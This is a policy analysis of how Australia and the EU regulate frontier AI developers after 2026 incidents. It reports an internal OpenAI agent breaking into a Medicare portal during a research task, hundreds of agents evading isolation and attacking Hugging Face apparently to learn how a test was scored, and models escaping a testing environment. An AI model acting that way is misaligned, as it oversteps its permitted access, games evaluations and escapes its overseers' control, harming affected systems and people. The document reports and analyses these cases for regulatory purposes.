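In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running only for its own research broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Six months earlier, the Australian government had decided to keep existing laws and regulators as the basis for governing AI. A device regulator can open a health chatbot and ask it questions, but it could not do that with an agent used only inside OpenAI. The agent had no customer in Australia, and the government learned of the break-in almost twelve weeks later, from an email.

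### The case for waiting

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight, for high-risk uses of AI and for the most capable general-purpose models. The Productivity Commission favours amending old laws before writing new ones. According to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), it called for a pause on the proposal until the government had done a "gap analysis" of which risks regulators could and could not already handle.

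The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A government that writes new rules without checking existing ones will duplicate some of them, and companies will pay to comply with both. But checking takes time, and models improve while officials do the analysis, so a gap in the law that looks small at the start may be large by the end.

The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the part of the plan that deals with risk, argues that Australia's laws are strong and "largely technology-neutral", meaning that they prohibit an outcome whatever tool is used to cause it. For example, a shop that misleads a customer breaks consumer law whether it does so through a salesperson or a chatbot. The Treasury had reviewed how consumer law applies to AI and found only minor points to clarify. The plan also counts the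 online safety codes and the financial regulators' guidance among existing protections.

Under the plan, each regulator handles AI in its own field and reports any gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute. The Institute studies both "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build and train models, and "downstream" harms to people. It can test, research and advise, but the regulators keep the legal powers, and they mostly work downstream. The Institute is therefore best placed to notice a dangerous model but cannot give its developer orders.

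Relying on regulators to report gaps has another weakness. A medical regulator will notice if its statute fits AI badly, because companies and doctors will complain, but it is much less likely to notice a risk that falls in nobody's field, because nobody would complain to it about one.

However, the government promised in the plan that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms required more regulation.

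### The stress test

Some researchers had already tried to find the gaps. In August 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian charity concerned with humanity's long-term future, published its AI Legislation Stress Test, a survey of 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. The survey adapted the method of the UK's National Risk Assessment, which rates how likely each threat is and how bad it would be. It also asked whether current government measures were adequate. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on cyber security strategy, gives the results for five threats:

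| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or worse harm likely within five years | High impact if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents, which fail at the task or fabricate results | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
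| Loss of control over an AI system | 93% | 18% | 74% |

"Likely" means a chance of at least 55%. Moderate harm starts at about nine deaths or A$20 million in damage, and high impact at 41 deaths or A$200 million.

Good Ancestors chose the threats and wrote the definitions behind these figures, and the same submission recommends an Australian AI Act. There is no register of AI experts from which to draw a random sample, and people who agree to answer an AI safety charity's questions about catastrophe are probably more worried than their colleagues. With 64 respondents, 86% is about 55 people. The adequacy question also lacks a baseline. Perhaps most of the same experts would have called the government's measures against ordinary online fraud inadequate too.

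The estimates of likelihood are weaker still. The Strategist article, which presents the same survey, says the experts' rating of loss of control is comparable to the UK's rating of pandemics. But officials can consult a long history of pandemics, while the experts' ratings are only informed opinion because there is no record of losing control of AI systems.

The description of unauthorised agent actions has proved much more accurate than the numbers. Good Ancestors defined the threat as an agent competently pursuing a goal its user did not intend. Its example was an agent that breaks into confidential databases when asked to gather market research, and something very similar happened ten months later.

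### The agent and the Medicare portal

On 23 November 2026, at a senator's request, the government tabled in Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show most of what happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, a harmless task. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and could use the internet.

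The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which compiles health statistics, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site where anyone can look up Medicare figures. It found that, without an account or password, it could send instructions through the public reporting page and the server would carry them out. It read parts of the site's program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also wrote a small test file to the server and read it back, which showed that it could change things on the server as well as read them.

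OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the agent got into three other systems.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
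|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw is real |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the incident |
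| 24 September | The government publishes terms of reference for a review |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's recommendations and announces a regulator |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, which was the date in the United States at the time. Counting from that date gives the often-quoted delay of 84 days, but the delay is 83 days when both dates are in Australian time.

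For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI does not seem to have known about the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of agent runs from training and testing. For the remaining 29 days it knew and did not tell the agency. It then sent an email at 2.42 in the morning to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The government took nine days from the email to inform its senior cyber officials and the AI Safety Institute, which it had created to watch for this kind of risk.

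OpenAI apologised on 29 September and admitted it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry.

### Which laws could apply

OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agent, which should have made the legal position simpler in one respect. Even so, none of the obvious laws fully covers the case.

Like British data protection law, Australia's Privacy Act 1988 protects only personal information, and the agent apparently took only program files and settings. If it had copied patients' records, much of the responsibility under the Act would have fallen on Services Australia, which must secure those records and tell people about a serious breach.

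Criminal law looks more promising, but proving intent would be difficult. The Commonwealth Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to data protected by a computer's access controls, and the offence can apply to people overseas. The prosecution has to prove that the accused intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. The staff who set the task intended to get a report on medical spending. The agent chose to break in, and the law does not treat an agent as a person who can commit a crime.

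A company can be guilty in its own right. Prosecutors can attribute intention to it if its board or senior managers permitted the offence, or if its corporate culture tolerated it. OpenAI may have been careless in running an agent on the internet with reduced safeguards, but that is not the same as permitting a break-in. Its silence after it found out in August doesn't show that it intended the break-in in June. Good Ancestors warned in 2025 that cybercrime offences may be hard to apply to agents because the harmful act and the guilty mind are separated.

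The cyber security laws have a different limit, which is that they put reporting duties on the organisation under attack. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires the operators of essential services to report serious incidents within hours or days, and the Cyber Security Act 2024 requires many businesses to report ransom payments. According to the Strategist article, the 2018 Act covers AI infrastructure only when it serves the government or other critical infrastructure, so an American laboratory running an experiment probably had no duty to report under it.

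A negligence claim would not require intention, but it would require damage, and Services Australia's losses seem to have been mostly staff time spent on investigation and repairs. Online safety law probably provides no recourse against an internal research agent, even under the new Digital Duty of Care.

Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution, but The Guardian reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law.

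### California's lawsuit

California is testing existing legal remedies against the same company for a worse incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes its investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another were communicating on an unapproved message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

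California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This claim concerns what the company did before the attack, so it avoids the question of human or machine intent that defeats the Australian hacking offence.

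California will still have to show what adequate safeguards would have been, and that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack of this kind. The failed isolation is good evidence on safeguards. On foreseeability, OpenAI can argue that nobody expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves. The break-in at the Medicare portal a month earlier is better evidence of poor monitoring than of a warning the company ignored, because OpenAI apparently didn't discover it until August, after the Hugging Face attack.

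Texas is relying on older laws. Bot Mutiny reports that the state's attorney general has sued OpenAI under Texas's consumer protection and children's online safety laws, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe. This approach works only for a product with customers and advertising, so it would not cover an agent that OpenAI kept for internal use.

Even if California wins, a lawsuit is a slow way to set a safety standard. The company learns from a judge, years later, what it should have done, and other developers have to work out whether the ruling applies to them. A state can also sue a company based in its own territory more easily than a foreign government can.

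### The rapid review

Australia's government set up a review of existing laws without waiting for a test case. The review's *Terms of Reference*, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on 24 September, covered whether those laws were fit for an incident involving AI, and specifically whether "current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms" were enough. The review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all on 10 November.

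That day the government released only the recommendations. Albanese suggested it was holding back the full report for national security reasons. The government has since published the full report as PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

The review found that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It also concluded that the government's procedures for cyber incidents are well designed for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials weren't sure whether it was new, so they didn't consider the wider questions early enough. These findings are less reassuring than the account of the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who told reporters that the report showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now".

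Several of the most important recommendations commit the government to little. The third is that it "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, including misaligned behaviour, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The fourth is that it explore ways to encourage prompt reports, including of near misses, for example by protecting companies that come forward. A company is more likely to admit a near miss if the admission can't become the main evidence against it. Australia already restricts how regulators can use some of the information that victims of cyber attacks give the authorities, and the review suggests something similar for AI developers.

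A reporting rule would have solved only part of the problem in June. A 72-hour limit, counted from when OpenAI recorded the incident, would have brought the news forward by nearly four weeks. Only better monitoring of its own agents could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, when it had nothing to report.

The eighth recommendation, on criminal law, is that officials consider penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model behaves harmfully when the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Liability would depend on the company's precautions rather than its intentions. Australia has had an offence of this type since 2024 for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials, and a company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures. For AI, the hard part would be deciding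 which steps were reasonable while the technology is changing quickly. According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, no other country has made companies liable on these terms.

Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, justified the change by saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the companies' leaders to be criminally liable because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough.

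The first two recommendations deserve more attention than the press gave them. They call for closer engagement with frontier developers, including staff secondments and exchanges, and for encouraging those companies to set up research and training in Australia so that the government has more influence over them. The review gives the good reason that developers know far more than anyone else about what their models can do.

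But close cooperation brings the risk of regulatory capture that worried Ayres and Braithwaite. Officials who have worked at a laboratory may come to share its view of what is reasonable, and a company with a large Australian research centre can threaten to close it. So far, however, the government has moved towards stricter rules.

### Six duties and a new regulator

On 10 November Albanese also announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. The government would consider six duties for them, according to the Guardian's report:

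1. Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
3. Notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents.
4. Allow independent evaluation of their models.
5. Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute, which the National AI Plan set up to give advice, would carry out the evaluations and so gain a role in enforcement.

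The duties are to become part of the Australian Standards for AI, which the government had announced in July along with an Office of AI. At that stage the government emphasised other issues. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) described a framework to address copyright, education, the workforce and energy, and Gupta's *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (2026) led with artists and data centres. The agent had already been inside the Medicare portal by then, but the government did not know. The incident very likely changed the policy, since the duties on safety and security followed within two months of the Prime Minister hearing about it.

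The first duty matters most for coverage because it would apply to an agent with no users, such as the one OpenAI was running in June. The duty might have required the company to cut the agent off from the internet, or at least to monitor what it did there.

Independent evaluation would probably have helped less. Evaluators usually test the version that a company plans to release, and this agent lacked the safeguards of a released model. They would have had to examine how OpenAI used its models internally, and the announcement doesn't say whether they could.

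EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the duties would be a condition of operating in Australia. This gives the government leverage over OpenAI, which does business there, but not over a laboratory with no Australian business whose agent gets into an Australian server. The duties would also do little about the misuse of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. At most, the duty to manage serious risks might make a developer think harder before publishing such a model.

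The enforcement gap could be wide too. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. Its members would be candidates for those jobs, but the question is fair, because a regulator with the power to fine OpenAI still has to understand what an agent did and why from logs that OpenAI supplies.

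The government says it will introduce the legislation in 2027 but has not set a more specific date. Albanese would not say directly whether the June incident would have breached the planned laws.

### How much of the original case survives

Defenders of existing law can concede all of this and still have a good argument. The Strategist article, by people who conducted the stress test, accepts that existing regulators have most AI risks under control. It says the medicines regulator is best placed to deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft. Nothing in the Medicare incident suggests that a new AI regulator would do either job better. A single AI authority would have to learn medicine, aviation and banking, and would then have to settle disputes with the regulators who already know those fields.

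They can also say that the incident was an ordinary security failure with an unusual cause, since the server would have responded the same way to a human intruder. The review says that the fundamentals of cyber security remain essential, and recommends reducing old technology and connecting fewer systems to the internet. In October several government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. Fixing such flaws protects a website from every kind of attacker, including AI agents whose developers have no connection to Australia.

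Patching protects one website at a time, while OpenAI could have stopped this agent from attacking any of them. No existing regulator was responsible for making it do so. A hospital, bank or agency that an agent attacks sees one strange event on its own server and can't tell that the same company's agents are doing similar things elsewhere. Only the developer has the whole record, and until a law requires otherwise, the developer decides when to share it and with whom.

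The two sides disagree partly because one looks at the number of harms and the other at their severity. Existing regulators can probably handle most AI harms, but the stress test's experts thought the worst outcomes would come from dangerous capabilities and loss of control, which no sector regulator covers. Their severity ratings rest on little data, so it is reasonable to doubt them. Readers who do will see a few gaps that targeted laws can close, while those who accept the ratings will think these two threats matter more than all the others combined.

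The June incident only partly settles this dispute. It showed that a capable agent can do what Good Ancestors described, even when its developer has strong commercial reasons to prevent it. However, the damage was far below the survey's threshold for moderate harm.

It is also unclear whether keeping the 2024 guardrails would have prevented the incident. They were mainly meant for high-risk settings such as health care and employment, and a research task about medical spending would not have looked high-risk. Even if the government had passed them, it might still have had no rule that clearly covered an unreleased agent.

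The government is easier to fault on the gap analysis. The Productivity Commission had asked for that work first, and the National AI Plan made it a continuing task for regulators, each reporting from its own field. When the government finally asked directly whether its laws could deal with an AI agent that broke into a computer on its own initiative, officials took 47 days to get from terms of reference to recommendations. Good Ancestors had published that question, with an example, in August 2025.

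## The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union already has the kind of law that Australia is planning. Its AI Act puts duties directly on companies that develop general-purpose models, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do for the largest developers. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet those duties. The code resembles a sector code in form, but the duties apply whatever customers use the model for, so they cover a developer even if it isn't a bank, a device maker or an online service.

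### The duties and the computing threshold

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Each developer must document its model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models.

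Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "models with systemic risk", have further duties. The term means that the models could cause serious harm across the EU. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of computing in training as a starting point, and presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need almost four months to do that many.

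A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The threshold is useful because a company can estimate how much computing it will use before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could stay below a fixed threshold. The Commission could designate such a model only if it noticed it.

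A developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from cyber attack. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties.

### What a company gets by signing

The code has three chapters. One provides a standard form for documenting a model, and another sets out steps for complying with copyright law. Both are for every developer of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

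Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the code. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show by other means that they meet them (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

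Signatories get less legal protection than companies that follow Ofcom's codes, whom the law treats as meeting the duty concerned. The EU code grants no "presumption of conformity", according to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory had broken the Act despite following every measure in the code, although that would be awkward because the Office had endorsed it.

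### From framework to incident report

Suppose a company is about to train a model that will cross the threshold. The safety and security chapter would take it through roughly these steps:

1. The company writes a framework that describes how it will judge and limit risks, and when during development it will run tests. The framework sets risk tiers, mostly according to what a model can do. One tier might begin where a model gives a novice real help with making a biological weapon.
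2. It identifies the risks. Every company must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyber attacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. It must also look for risks particular to its own model.
3. It evaluates the model. Testers must try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Independent evaluators must take part too, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the company can't find anyone qualified.
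4. It compares the results with its tiers, leaves a margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back, and then assess the risk again.
5. It applies safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, or releasing it in stages. It must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, including by its own staff.
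6. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report that explains the decision. It does not have to wait for the Office's approval, as the maker of a medical device usually must.

The company also has to name the people responsible for all this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of this part of the chapter, distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and assuring that the system functions. The study found that this part most needed clarification, more than a year after the code was published, so it proposes a checklist.

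After release, the company must monitor the model and report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days of learning of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber security breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI told Services Australia about the break-in at the Medicare portal 29 days after recording it. A five-day limit would have been much better, but the code sends the report to the AI Office, which would still have to inform Services Australia.

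The code's main weakness is its fourth step, in which each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. Two companies could get the same test results, follow their own frameworks, and reach opposite decisions. The AI Office can challenge a framework it considers inadequate, but the code gives it no common limit to cite. Such a limit would be hard to write because there is little agreement on how to measure, for example, a model's ability to manipulate people.

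### Thirteen months to a code, twenty-five to enforcement

| Date | Step | Months since the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | Date of the AI Act | 0 |
| 10 July 2025 | Commission publishes the code | 13 |
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties begin | 13½ |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office can investigate and fine | 25½ |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement begins for models already on the market in August 2025 | 37½ |

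The last two dates follow the timetable in EOC's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, under which enforcement begins after one year for new models and two years for existing ones.

The code came about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. Even so, the working groups finished it just over nine months after their first meeting, less than half the time that New Zealand's biometric code or Australia's chatbot codes took.

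That comparison is unfair to the sector codes, though, because their statutes already existed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before the enforcement powers began. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, which took much less time than writing a new law would have.

The EU has amended the Act once, fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the rules on AI, and in the following months legislators added a ban on AI systems that make fake intimate images of real people or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as any system that can predictably be made to do it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Unlike Britain's Online Safety Act, the ban applies whether or not users share the images, so it could cover a private chatbot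 such as the separate Grok service that Ofcom could not investigate.

The code is legally simpler to update, because the AI Office can encourage a revision and the Commission then assesses whether the result is adequate. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on review and adaptation. But a company that dislikes a stricter version could decline to sign it. The Commission can't write a binding replacement as easily as Australia's Commissioner can write a standard, and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act.

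Much of the adaptation may happen without changing the code, because companies must keep their own frameworks up to date. If a new model turns out to be good at running other AI agents, its developer can add tests for that within weeks. Ayres and Braithwaite expected firm-by-firm rules to adapt this quickly, but they also wanted public approval of each firm's rules, which the EU code does not require.

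### Who drafted it

Independent experts, mostly academics, chaired the working groups and wrote the text, whereas in Australia trade associations drafted the codes. The four groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society took part.

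Participants in drafting the code did not all have the same access. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups mostly had to submit questions online and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Some extra contact makes sense because developers know things about their models that nobody else does, but private meetings also let them argue their case without critics there to respond.

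The drafts changed in ways that suited developers:

- The third draft, in March 2025, dropped the performance indicators that the earlier text had used to measure whether a company was keeping its commitments. The drafters said they had strengthened the reporting commitments instead.
- The same draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks every company had to assess to a list of risks to consider. Civil society groups objected that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional.
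- The number of commitments fell from 18 in the third draft to 12 in the final code.

The last change matters least, because the drafters merged many of the commitments. The final code also kept provisions that companies probably wanted removed, including outside evaluators and short deadlines for reporting incidents.

Meta also objected to the code and refused to sign it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The US mission to the EU objected in an April 2025 letter to the Commission. Associations of authors, musicians and publishers complained that the final copyright chapter did not address their main concerns.

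When the final version appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called it "Co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. That was odd praise for a safety code, but she was trying to persuade companies to sign a voluntary document. The drafting changes show industry influence. By Carpenter and Moss's definition they fall short of capture, because the code still makes companies do what the Act intended, and its largest public opponent was one of the largest developers.

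### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026. Their absence is a significant gap, because many businesses build on their open models and the safety chapter would apply to any of those models that crosses the threshold.

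Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes these powers as significant. The Office can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company can face a fine solely for refusing to answer a request for information.

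| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| September | Commission presses developers that have not published summaries of their training data, and acknowledges a missing incident report from OpenAI |
| By 14 October | AI Office sends further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies |
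| 6 December | Commission is still assessing the replies, with no formal case open |

The first date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and dates them a week later. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels matter because a customer or an employee may learn that something has gone wrong before the AI Office does.

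In May, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to send the incident report the Act requires. OpenAI had signed the code, which sets reporting deadlines measured in days, so this is the clearest known failure under it. The AI Office had no power to impose fines in May, and it has announced no penalty since.

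The October requests concerned the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and break-ins by an Anthropic model at three organisations. Euronews first reported the story in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the AI Office sent the requests after finding the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. Formal cases could open in December or be delayed until January.

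About three months passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and the specific questions. Ofcom contacted X within days of the Grok images but had reached no finding after nine months, so acting early doesn't guarantee a quick result.

The AI Office is also small for the job. Just before the new powers took effect, the EU presented an enforcement team of 38 people (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The policy group Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Omnibus now requires adequate resources for the AI Office, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

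### Models that stay inside the company

The planned investigations depend on whether the Act's duties apply while a company is still testing a model, which the Act does not make clear. The Commission told Soares that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The code is consistent with that view, since it requires companies to test models during development and protect the weights from theft at every stage.

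The case against begins with the AI Act itself, which Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, calls product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes pre-release research. Both break-ins happened during testing, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them.

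The Commission could make two arguments from the Act's text. First, the Act's research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent with a live internet connection was arguably operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. Second, a recital provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide how courts interpret a law, but they can't add duties that its articles leave out.

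The answer probably depends on the company's plans for the model:

- If the company intends to release the model in the EU, the duties very likely apply once it is on sale, and the company would then have to show how it assessed risks during development. It is less clear whether the AI Office can act before release.
- If the company uses a special version of a released model internally, for example with some safeguards removed, the model is already on the market. The Commission's guidelines treat further development by the same company as part of the same model's life, so the AI Office would have a good argument that the risk assessment should have covered that version.
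- If the company never intends to release the model, the AI Office's argument is weakest. It would have to rely mostly on the recital.

The remedies have the same limit. Ordering a model off the EU market has no effect if it was never there, although a fine based on worldwide turnover would still hurt the company. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can also shut down the model and switch to another. He suggests that regulators clarify what safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem. That would have addressed what went wrong at OpenAI more directly than a ban on sales.

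### The dispute over sector law

A rule for developers still leaves out much of what makes an AI product safe. In the earlier example, the clinic can receive a diagnostic product that performs badly on its patients even if the developer tested its model thoroughly. The AI Act addresses this with separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, as well as AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device.

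Safety laws already covered these products. The maker of the melanoma app would have to manage risks and keep technical files under both the EU's medical device law and the AI Act. Manufacturers complained of having to comply twice, the "double regulation" problem that BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* describes. But device law requires the app to be safe and work as claimed, while the AI Act sets specific requirements for the quality of the training data, which would cover, for instance, whether the photographs included enough people with dark skin.

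The Act had already dealt with this overlap in two ways. For aircraft, it mostly defers to aviation law, and officials write the Act's requirements into the aviation rules. For medical devices, lifts and many other products, it applies alongside the sector law. In the spring of 2026, a dispute over which products should get which treatment delayed agreement on the Omnibus past the expected date in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

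Under the compromise, machinery is now treated like aircraft, and the Commission must write the AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028. The treatment of the other products is unchanged, except that the Commission can now limit particular AI Act requirements for them if the sector law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well on the point concerned and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt legal acts specifying the systems and requirements affected.

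For the melanoma app, the Commission might decide that the device law's risk-management rules are equivalent and excuse the maker from a second set. It would have more trouble excusing the maker from the training-data rules, unless the device law added similar ones. Deciding what is equivalent therefore requires comparing the two laws in detail for each product. Manufacturers have a strong interest in the result, and patients' groups are much less likely to follow the process. The comparison could be a better test for regulatory capture than the code was, because the Commission will have to publish its conclusions and anyone can check them against the two laws.

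The Official Journal published the reform on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The reform also postponed the high-risk rules, from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products. Until the rules apply, a bank in the EU that scores loan applicants with AI answers mainly to its banking supervisor and the data protection authority, much as a British bank does.

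The new power to limit requirements does not extend to the duties on developers of general-purpose models. But the AI Office's authority stops at some sector boundaries. The Omnibus made it the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except for regulated products and certain systems that financial institutions and police forces provide. If OpenAI sold a diagnostic product in Europe, the AI Office would supervise the model and national medical device authorities would supervise the product.
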